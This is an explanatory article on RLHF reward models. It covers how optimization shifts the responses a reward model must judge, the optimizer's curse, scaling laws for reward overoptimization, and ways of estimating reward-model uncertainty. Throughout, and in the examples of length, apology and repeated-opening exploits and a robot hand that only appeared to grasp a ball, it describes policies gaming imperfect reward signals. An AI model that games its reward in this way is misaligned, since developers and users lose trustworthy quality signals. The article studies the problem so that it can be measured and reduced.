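# Can a reward model's uncertainty estimates be trusted on the outputs that optimization produces?

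## How does optimizing against a reward model change the data it has to judge?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone or a clear summary, because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they can't define a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any prompt and response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such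 as mathematics and code, but developers still rely on it where quality is a matter of judgment.

Optimizing a language model against a reward model changes what the language model writes, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from. Any estimate of how uncertain those scores are also has to work on these new responses. Both may have been tested carefully, but on the old responses. Whether the uncertainty estimate is still informative depends on how the responses change, which can be described mathematically, and fairly exactly, for the standard method.

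### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on human comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a person's verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The responses in such datasets often come from a mixture of models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human comparisons, drew on 17 models that were popular in August 2024, used two different models for each prompt, and kept the three annotations per task that agreed best with one another. A developer who fits a reward model to such data is mostly fitting it to the writing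 of other models.

To turn verdicts into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers one item to another at the first strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength of a response y to a prompt x is e raised to the power r(x, y), dividing top and bottom by the first strength gives

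P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only differences count: adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. In practice the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of

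−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over the collected comparisons. A lead of 2 for the response that the person chose costs 0.13, while a lead of 2 for the other response costs 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. The loss contains no term for responses that nobody compared. There the score is whatever the fitted network happens to extrapolate.

### Noise in judgments and lack of data

People do not always give the same verdict when they repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. When the first verdict had been only "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 cases, not far above chance. People also disagree with one another. The human annotators for *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, agreed in nearly 80% of cases, which the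 paper considers high compared with a range of 60% to 75%.

More data would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from having too few labels, so more labels can reduce it. The appendix of *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, separates the two with a standard identity. The total variance of a verdict equals the variance of the predicted probability across plausible reward models, plus the average variance within each model.

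Suppose two reward models fit the existing data equally well, and both predict that people will split 50–50 on a new pair. The total variance is 0.25, all of it from noise in people's judgments. Now suppose one model predicts 90% and the other 10%. The average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now epistemic, and collecting labels on that pair would show which model is wrong. A single reward model that outputs a single score cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because a prediction near 50% may reflect either a real split in opinion or ignorance of what people prefer. This is why Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write that such models provide no uncertainty at all.

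The usual test of stated probabilities is calibration, or how closely they match observed frequencies. *RewardUQ* groups similar predictions and compares the average prediction in each group with how often people actually preferred the response. The weighted average of the gaps is the expected calibration error. The paper also tests uncertainty intervals by measuring how far observed frequencies fall outside them. Both figures are averages over an evaluation dataset, so they show only whether a model is calibrated on the kind of responses in that dataset.

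### What the optimization step does

In the third step the language model becomes the policy: a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. Developers could simply train it for the highest average reward, but they expect the reward model to be imperfect and so add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is the model before this step. The standard objective is to maximize

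E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the policy's average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, in nats. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) under the new policy. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a smaller β allows stronger optimization.

This objective has an exact solution, which both Liu and colleagues and Hahami and colleagues use:

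π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason takes one line. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, the best choice is π = π*. Real training algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps, only approximate this solution. It is still the target they aim at.

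Under the formula, optimization multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β), so each additional β of predicted reward multiplies its odds against another response by e, about 2.7. A lead of 2 in predicted reward multiplies the odds by about 7 when β = 1 and by nearly 3,000 when β = 0.25.

Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against the reward model, but without further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward.

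### One rare response

Consider an invented prompt for which the reference policy writes some response B with probability 0.1%. The reward model gives B a score of 2, but its true reward, in the sense of what people would say if asked, is −1. Every other response has a reward of 0, and the reward model has that right. The solution above then gives:

| Policy | Share of B | Average predicted reward | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
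|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.7% | 0.015 | −0.007 | 0.008 |
| β = 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| β = 0.25 | 75% | 1.50 | −0.75 | 4.6 |
| β = 0.2 | 96% | 1.91 | −0.96 | 6.4 |

At β = 1, the policy barely changes. Between β = 0.5 and β = 0.25, B goes from a rare answer to the policy's usual one, reaching half of its answers near β = 0.29. The predicted reward rises throughout while the true reward falls. In real training, the true reward tends to rise before it stalls or falls, and researchers call that later stage overoptimization. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. B appears in about 1% of batches of 10 samples and about 63% of batches of 1,000, and the system returns it whenever it appears.

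A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference policy would contain B about once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would not contain B at all. Calibration measured on the reference policy would also look good. The reward model predicts that people will prefer B to any other response 88% of the time, but they would actually prefer it 27% of the time. Only one in 500 pairs drawn from the reference policy compares B with a different response, so the expected calibration error is about 0.001. Among pairs drawn from the policy at β = 0.25, more than a third do, and the error is about 0.23. The reward model is the same in both cases, and so is the way people would judge each response. Only the mix of responses has changed, which statisticians call a covariate shift.

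### The optimizer's curse

Although B is placed exactly where it does the most harm, selection makes a bad response like it likely. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

The smallest case has two options, both truly worth 0. Each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, so each is right on average. At least one estimate is +1 in three of the four possible combinations, and both are −1 in the fourth, so the higher estimate averages 0.5. Both options are worth 0, so the whole 0.5 is bias from selecting the higher estimate.

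The average overestimate of the chosen option grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value with independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average with three options, and by 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim also proves that, in general, the average overestimate cannot be negative. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the chosen option is worth no more than the truly best one. The overestimate on the chosen option is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option, which averages zero.

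The effect is weaker when errors are correlated or when the options really differ in quality. If the two estimates in the small case always err in the same direction, the higher one is right on average, because there is nothing to select between. For a reward model, only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt matter, because an error shared by all of them cancels out of both the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the optimized policy. Differences in quality also shrink the overestimate. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007), which replaces wrong figures in the original, gives an average overestimate among three options of 0.54 when their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) expresses the same trade-off as a proportion. If half of the variation among measured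 scores is noise, then half of the winner's lead over the average is illusory. This may not help much when a policy already writes decent answers, since the real differences between its candidates could be small compared with the errors in their scores.

The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the option with the highest estimate may well be the right one to choose, even if its estimate is too high. This holds when all the estimates are about equally reliable, but it can fail when some are much less reliable than others, because the highest estimate then tends to belong to an option with a large error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* works through a harmful case, in which a change has a true effect of −1 and its measurement is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The measurement comes out positive about 16% of the time, and is then too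 high by 1.53 on average. A language model can write an enormous number of rare responses about which the reward model has little information, and optimization promotes the bad ones that get a positive score by luck, even if they are a small fraction of the total.

More data would shrink random errors like these, but it would not eliminate the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example without noise. The true value of a setting t rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak just before t = 1, then drops steeply back to 0. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data spread evenly over all settings. If the peak is at t = 0.99, the line's root-mean-square error is less than 6% of the peak value. The line is highest at t = 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the peak value, but the true value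 there is 0. The model is misspecified because no straight line through the origin matches the true values everywhere. Refitting it to a fresh, unlimited sample would give the same line. Disagreement between refits, a common way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, would therefore be zero even at t = 1, where the prediction fails.

Bastani and colleagues also show that a sufficiently flexible model can fail in a similar way, because the techniques that prevent overfitting bias its predictions where data are thin. To gauge how large the effect might be in practice, they simulated assigning refugees to cities under conditions where no assignment method could beat chance. The standard model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. None of this work involves language models, and a reward model is far more flexible than a straight line. But a reward model also has a small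 region of large error that an optimizer is free to move into, and the space of possible responses is much larger than the space of settings in either example.

### The loop as a map from model to data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides a compact notation for models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The notation uses a function D, here called the distribution map, which takes a model's parameters θ to the distribution of data that results from using the model. In RLHF, the reward model's parameters θ determine a reward r_θ, which determines a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r_θ/β). That policy determines D(θ), the distribution of data that someone would collect by drawing prompts, sampling pairs of responses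 from the policy and asking people to compare them. The bank's model changes how likely a given applicant is to default, whereas the reward model in the basic RLHF loop changes only which responses appear, not how people judge a given response.

β controls how strongly the data depend on the reward model. Suppose a slightly different training run gave B a score of 1 instead of 2 in the invented example. At β = 1, the optimized policy's share of B would fall from 0.7% to 0.3%, which few people would notice. At β = 0.25, it would fall from 75% to 5%.

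Machine-learning systems have always had to cope with drifting data. Vocabulary changes, new topics come up, users come and go. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the general study of drift allows for any cause whatever, whereas here the model in use determines the distribution, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. RLHF adds a direction to this. Write the predicted reward as the true reward plus an error, r_θ = r + e. The optimized policy is then

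π_θ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(e/β).

The first two factors together give the policy that a perfect reward model would have produced. The third depends only on the error. It weights each response by the exponential of its overestimate divided by β, so the average error under the optimized policy is never lower than under the ideal one, and it is higher whenever errors differ between the responses the ideal policy might write. When vocabulary drifts, a model's errors on the new words may go either way and partly cancel, but optimization systematically favors overestimates. For B the error is 3, so at β = 0.25 the third factor multiplies its odds by about 160,000, raising its share from the 0.002% it would have under a perfect reward model to 75%.

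The same concentration makes the error easy to find afterwards. A sample of 1,000 responses from the optimized policy would contain B about 750 times, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough to correct its score. But the correction changes the reward model's parameters, and optimizing against the new model produces a new policy, whose responses nobody has compared yet. Retraining would leave a reward model unchanged only if it were already the best fit to the data its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

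## How far can optimization go before the true reward falls?

In the invented example above, the true reward fell from the start, but in real training it usually rises for a while first. Finding the turning point with human judges is expensive, because they would have to compare responses from many stages of training, and neighbouring stages differ only slightly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a reward model.

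### A reward model in place of people

They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project and treated its scores as the true reward. Researchers now call such a model a gold reward model. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. Gold scores take little compute, so they could track the "true" reward throughout optimization. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this gap in size reflects how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

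One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n sampling at n = 10 selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on individual prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### Where the curve peaks

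Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. A different simple curve fits the results for each optimization method, and both curves have a coefficient a for the initial gains and a coefficient b for the downward bend. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak, but the paper plots the coefficients without printing their values, so the exact peaks can be given only in terms of a and b.

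| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Peak at d = | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Share of the peak gain at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence | 75% | 85% |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

The curves are flat near the top, so a developer who stops well short of the peak loses little true reward. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

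Larger proxies postponed the decline. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so a small change in b can move it far. With made-up values, if b falls by a quarter, so that a/b rises from 3 to 4, the peak moves from 55 nats to about 400 and roughly doubles in height. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, so policy size made little difference.

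No single limit on KL divergence is safe in general. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain, so a limit that suits one method is wrong for the other. Gao and colleagues ran most of their training without a KL penalty (β = 0), and when they added one, the gold score at any given divergence did not improve. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

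### Why the true reward falls, and when a KL penalty fails

The optimizer's curse explains why the true reward lags behind the predicted one, but it does not by itself explain why the true reward falls. If true rewards and errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of a response's lead in score is real, so the true reward keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to rules that hold in the training data but fail outside it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that came to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

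Independent noise can do more damage if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example.

A made-up case shows why the tail of the reward model's error distribution matters for the KL penalty. Suppose errors above x have probability 1/x³ under the reference policy. Moving 1% of the policy's probability onto responses with errors above 1,000 raises the average predicted reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.15 nats. Moving 0.01% onto responses with errors above 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. If the tail were thin, with probability e^(−x), either move would produce a divergence of about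 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if the predicted reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average predicted reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. These policies are almost identical to the reference policy, so their true reward is almost the same, provided that the true reward is not also heavy-tailed. No value of β rules them out. The theorem doesn't show that training would find these policies, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training probably wouldn't. Bounding the reward also prevents the problem, but it distorts tasks in which rare, enormous gains or losses matter, such as trading.

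With thin tails, the true reward can keep rising as optimization gets stronger, provided the reward model's error is independent of the true reward across the reference policy's responses. The previous section wrote the optimized policy as π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(e/β), up to a constant, where r is the true reward and e is the error. If e is independent of r, the factor exp(e/β) favours good and bad responses equally. The true reward then rises as β shrinks, just as it would with a perfect reward model, as long as the tails are thin enough for the constant to stay finite.

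Real reward models may well have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, although its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, and a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the reference policy but raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence against the catastrophic case, but it covers only two models, both small by current standards, and it describes their scores rather than their errors. A sample of 16,000 also gives no information about much rarer responses. A policy 20 nats from the reference policy could consist entirely of responses that the reference policy produces once in nearly 500 million samples.

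The assumption that errors are independent of the true reward looks much less likely to hold. Gao and colleagues observed a fall in true reward, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true reward caused it, since thin-tailed, independent errors would not have. They give an example in which the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, but occur only on responses whose true reward is within one standard deviation of average. Under strong selection, nearly all the top scores go to these middling responses, so the true reward ends up at most one standard deviation above average. A good uncertainty estimate would help here because the misleading scores are the noisy ones. It would help less with the length rule if every plausible reward model had learned that rule.

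### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it on a larger scale. In their theory, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. Two things then limit how much any policy can gain over the reference policy:

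- A policy within K nats of the reference policy can gain at most s·√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, choosing among the relevant ones that someone has compared gains at most s·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller limit applies, so moving much further than log(pM) nats gains nothing. Ten times as many comparisons would add only about 2.3 nats to that distance. The theory explains why the true reward has a ceiling, but not why it falls. To show that a policy can get near the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the average true reward given the data. Optimizing harder against such a proxy never lowers the average true reward, which can fall only if the proxy extrapolates wrongly.

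The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers measured the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the data do not settle the exact formula, but they do show that returns diminish very quickly. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted samples by the exponential formula instead of picking the best one. They did not train policies by reinforcement learning or use human labels.

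### Human judges, and training without a separate reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found the same rise and fall with human labelers before anyone simulated it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained policies to summarize Reddit posts using a range of values of β, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. The policies they tested reached at least 250 nats. The study covers a single task with an early reward model, but it shows that the decline is not an artefact of using a gold model.

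Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimized policy so that β · log(π/π_ref) acts as the reward, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Its offline form never scores a new response during training, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that it still overoptimizes. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best results came after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about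 equally well. The smallest model's win rate declined almost at once, while the largest model's showed little or no decline under one of the methods, IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. The loss is lowest whenever the policy makes the first two responses equally likely. It can do this by splitting its probability evenly between them, or by giving each the same tiny share and nearly everything to the third response, which appears in neither comparison.

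### What a gold model cannot show

The error that matters to a developer has two parts:

proxy − human = (proxy − gold) + (gold − human).

A gold-model experiment measures exactly how far a proxy's score is from the gold model's on any response, so it shows how well a small model recovers a known function from limited comparisons. It doesn't measure how far the gold model is from what people want. If the two models share a mistake, optimization can keep raising both scores after people would have started to object to the responses. In the riddle experiment, the gold model scored the answer about potholes, which won at n = 30,000, slightly higher than the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models may limit how well their results transfer. They also point out that labels can differ from what people want, as when a robotic hand learned only to look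 as if it were grasping a ball.

The second part of the error can change a study's conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges in place of numerical reward models. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. It clearly favoured policies trained with one kind of proxy judge, but a larger Qwen3 model preferred the stories from those policies in only 42 of 80 pairs, which is close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage opened with the same line. A judge that sees one pair at a time is unlikely to detect such repetition. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different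 families, which makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out.

### Does accuracy on a test set predict the decline?

Before training a policy, developers could use a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons to predict how much optimization it can withstand, but the evidence that this works is weak. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that proxy reward models with equal loss on test data would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Later, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of different quality. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the accuracy of the reward implied by a policy and the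 policy's win rate.

One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed collection of responses, whereas training applies the reward model only to the current policy's responses. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Optimization depends on exp(r/β), so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives all of them nearly equal scores will barely change the policy.

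The answer also depends on the method of optimization. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark tested with 113 reward models, strongly predict how well the models perform in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it also matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model. A fixed benchmark may work better for best-of-n because sampling with modest n stays close to the reference policy (16 samples amount to a KL divergence of 1.8 nats). But benchmarks can also predict best-of-n results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual users. The rank correlation between its scores and the models' results in use was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For two other benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

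Most of these studies relate accuracy to a policy's quality, not to the point at which that quality starts to fall. Raychev and colleagues come closer, because they followed each policy through training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge rated the direct judge's policy higher at its peak. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, losing 130 Elo points on average by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as format, so reasoning itself may not have caused these differences. But even within a single reasoning judge's training run, a version saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version at 82.3%.

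Accuracy counts every test pair equally, while optimization gives most weight to the responses that the reward model overrates, such as B in the invented example. Stiennon and colleagues found a milder version of this with ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the model before reward optimization, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the optimized policy. Their learned reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on the optimized policy's summaries. Measuring that agreement required new human labels, because those summaries did not exist until the policy had been trained.

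## How is a reward model's uncertainty estimated, and on what data is it tested?

Accuracy on a test set is a single figure for a whole reward model. An uncertainty estimate instead attaches a number u(x, y) to every score r(x, y), which gives an interval

r(x, y) ± c · u(x, y),

where the constant c sets the width. Researchers have several ways of computing u, which capture different kinds of uncertainty and need very different amounts of computing. Almost all of their tests, however, use responses that someone collected in advance.

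### Why scores must be centered

The most common approach is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and measure how much their scores differ. But the scores can differ even when the models agree about which response people will prefer, because the Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Suppose one reward model gives two responses to a prompt the scores 1 and 0, and another gives them 6 and 5. Both predict that people will prefer the first response 73% of the time, yet the two scores for each response have a standard deviation of 3.5. With c = 2, the intervals would allow the first response's lead to be anything from −13 to 15.

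Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that taking the minimum or median score across models is meaningless unless the models share the same constant for each prompt. They therefore add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to

(r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²,

which pushes the two scores in each comparison to be symmetric around zero. Both models in the example would then give scores near 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as crucial but often overlooked, although its own search for the best settings left the penalty out for three of the ten base models on which it trained ensembles of small heads.

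The penalty applies only to pairs in the training data, so the models' constants may differ again on new prompts. Subtracting each model's average score over a set of responses to the same prompt removes the constant exactly, and *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) defines its relative rewards this way. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider the uncertainty of a single response's score ill-defined when the reward model is trained on comparisons. Their model instead takes two responses and predicts the difference in their scores, which the comparisons determine. Reward models trained on numerical ratings avoid the problem because the ratings fix the scale.

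### Disagreement between models

An ensemble consists of J reward models trained from different random starting points, sometimes on different samples of the data. The reward is the mean of their scores r₁, …, r_J, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

r̄ = (1/J) · Σ rⱼ  and  u = √( Σ (rⱼ − r̄)² / (J − 1) ).

The ensemble members should agree where the training comparisons determine the score, but elsewhere each extrapolates differently. More labels would reduce their disagreement, so the spread of their scores is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, though it doesn't reveal errors that all members share.

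Ensemble members differ most when they don't share a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. For a given task and size, accuracy on held-out data varied across the 25 reward models with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely distinguish them. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model several times just to estimate uncertainty.

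Ensembles can use less compute by sharing one pretrained network and varying only a smaller part. The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding z, a long list of numbers, and in *RewardUQ* 20 small "heads" each compute a score from z. A penalty can keep each head's parameters near their random starting values so that the heads don't become too similar. Because every head uses the same z, the ensemble's scores cannot reflect differences between responses that z does not encode.

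Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network's weights. *RewardUQ* trains an ensemble of eight adapters, each with its own output layer. The adapters act throughout the network, so the ensemble's members can also differ in how they compute the embedding. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) adds a training term that encourages the adapters to differ. This slightly improved accuracy and calibration on a test set.

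Monte Carlo dropout produces an ensemble from a single model. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, usually to prevent overfitting. If it stays on during scoring, the same response gets a slightly different score each time, and the mean and standard deviation over many random selections serve as r̄ and u. *RewardUQ* tests a version built on DPO, with β · log(π/π_ref) as the score and 20 random selections just before the final layer. The spread depends on the data and on the dropout rate, which the developer has to choose.

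### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to work out how tightly the comparisons constrain a single model. A Bayesian linear head computes the score as r = θᵀz, a weighted sum of the entries of a fixed embedding. It begins with a normal prior on the weights θ, with mean zero and variance 1/λ, and finds the weights that best fit the prior and the comparisons together. The exact distribution of plausible weights has no simple form. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution around the best fit, with covariance H⁻¹, where H measures how sharply the loss curves there:

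H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, d is the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's, and p is the predicted probability of the verdict. Because the score is linear in θ, its standard deviation is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the factor p(1 − p), so updating H takes less computation. Suppose embeddings have two entries, λ = 1, and in all 99 training comparisons the responses differ by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

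This simplified calculation of u doesn't use people's choices, so u would be the same if they had reversed half of them. u measures how unfamiliar an embedding is, which predicts the error well only if true reward is close to linear in z. In the earlier straight-line example, u would shrink towards zero even though the line has a large error at the edge.

Some variants do not keep the embedding fixed. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter. Xu and colleagues train the whole network and replace the linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They divide the predicted lead by a factor that increases with this uncertainty, so predicted probabilities for unfamiliar pairs move towards 50%.

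### Spread in people's ratings

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, estimate how much ratings vary. They train on HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates responses on attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and training minimizes, up to a constant,

log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²),

where R is the actual rating. If very similar responses receive ratings of 2 and 4 equally often, the best fit is μ = 3 and s = 1, and it stays there after a million ratings. This s describes noise in judgments.

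Whether s is informative depends on the loss. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a score at random from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation s, and minimizing its squared error from the rating R. On average that error is (R − μ)² + s², so training pushes s towards zero regardless of the ratings, and in practice s fell to around 0.01. This version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 91.7 for the version with the informative s, which started from the same base model. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response.

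To estimate epistemic uncertainty as well, they trained three such models and took the largest gap between their scores. They used random multiplications such as 233 × 6124 as a stand-in for unfamiliar data, and both the gaps and the predicted spreads were larger than on HelpSteer2. But the HelpSteer2 examples came from the training set, and a multiplication is easy to tell apart from a request for advice. A fluent response that a policy has learned to write because it scores well would be a much harder test. In a separate check on 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy was higher on responses with low uncertainty.

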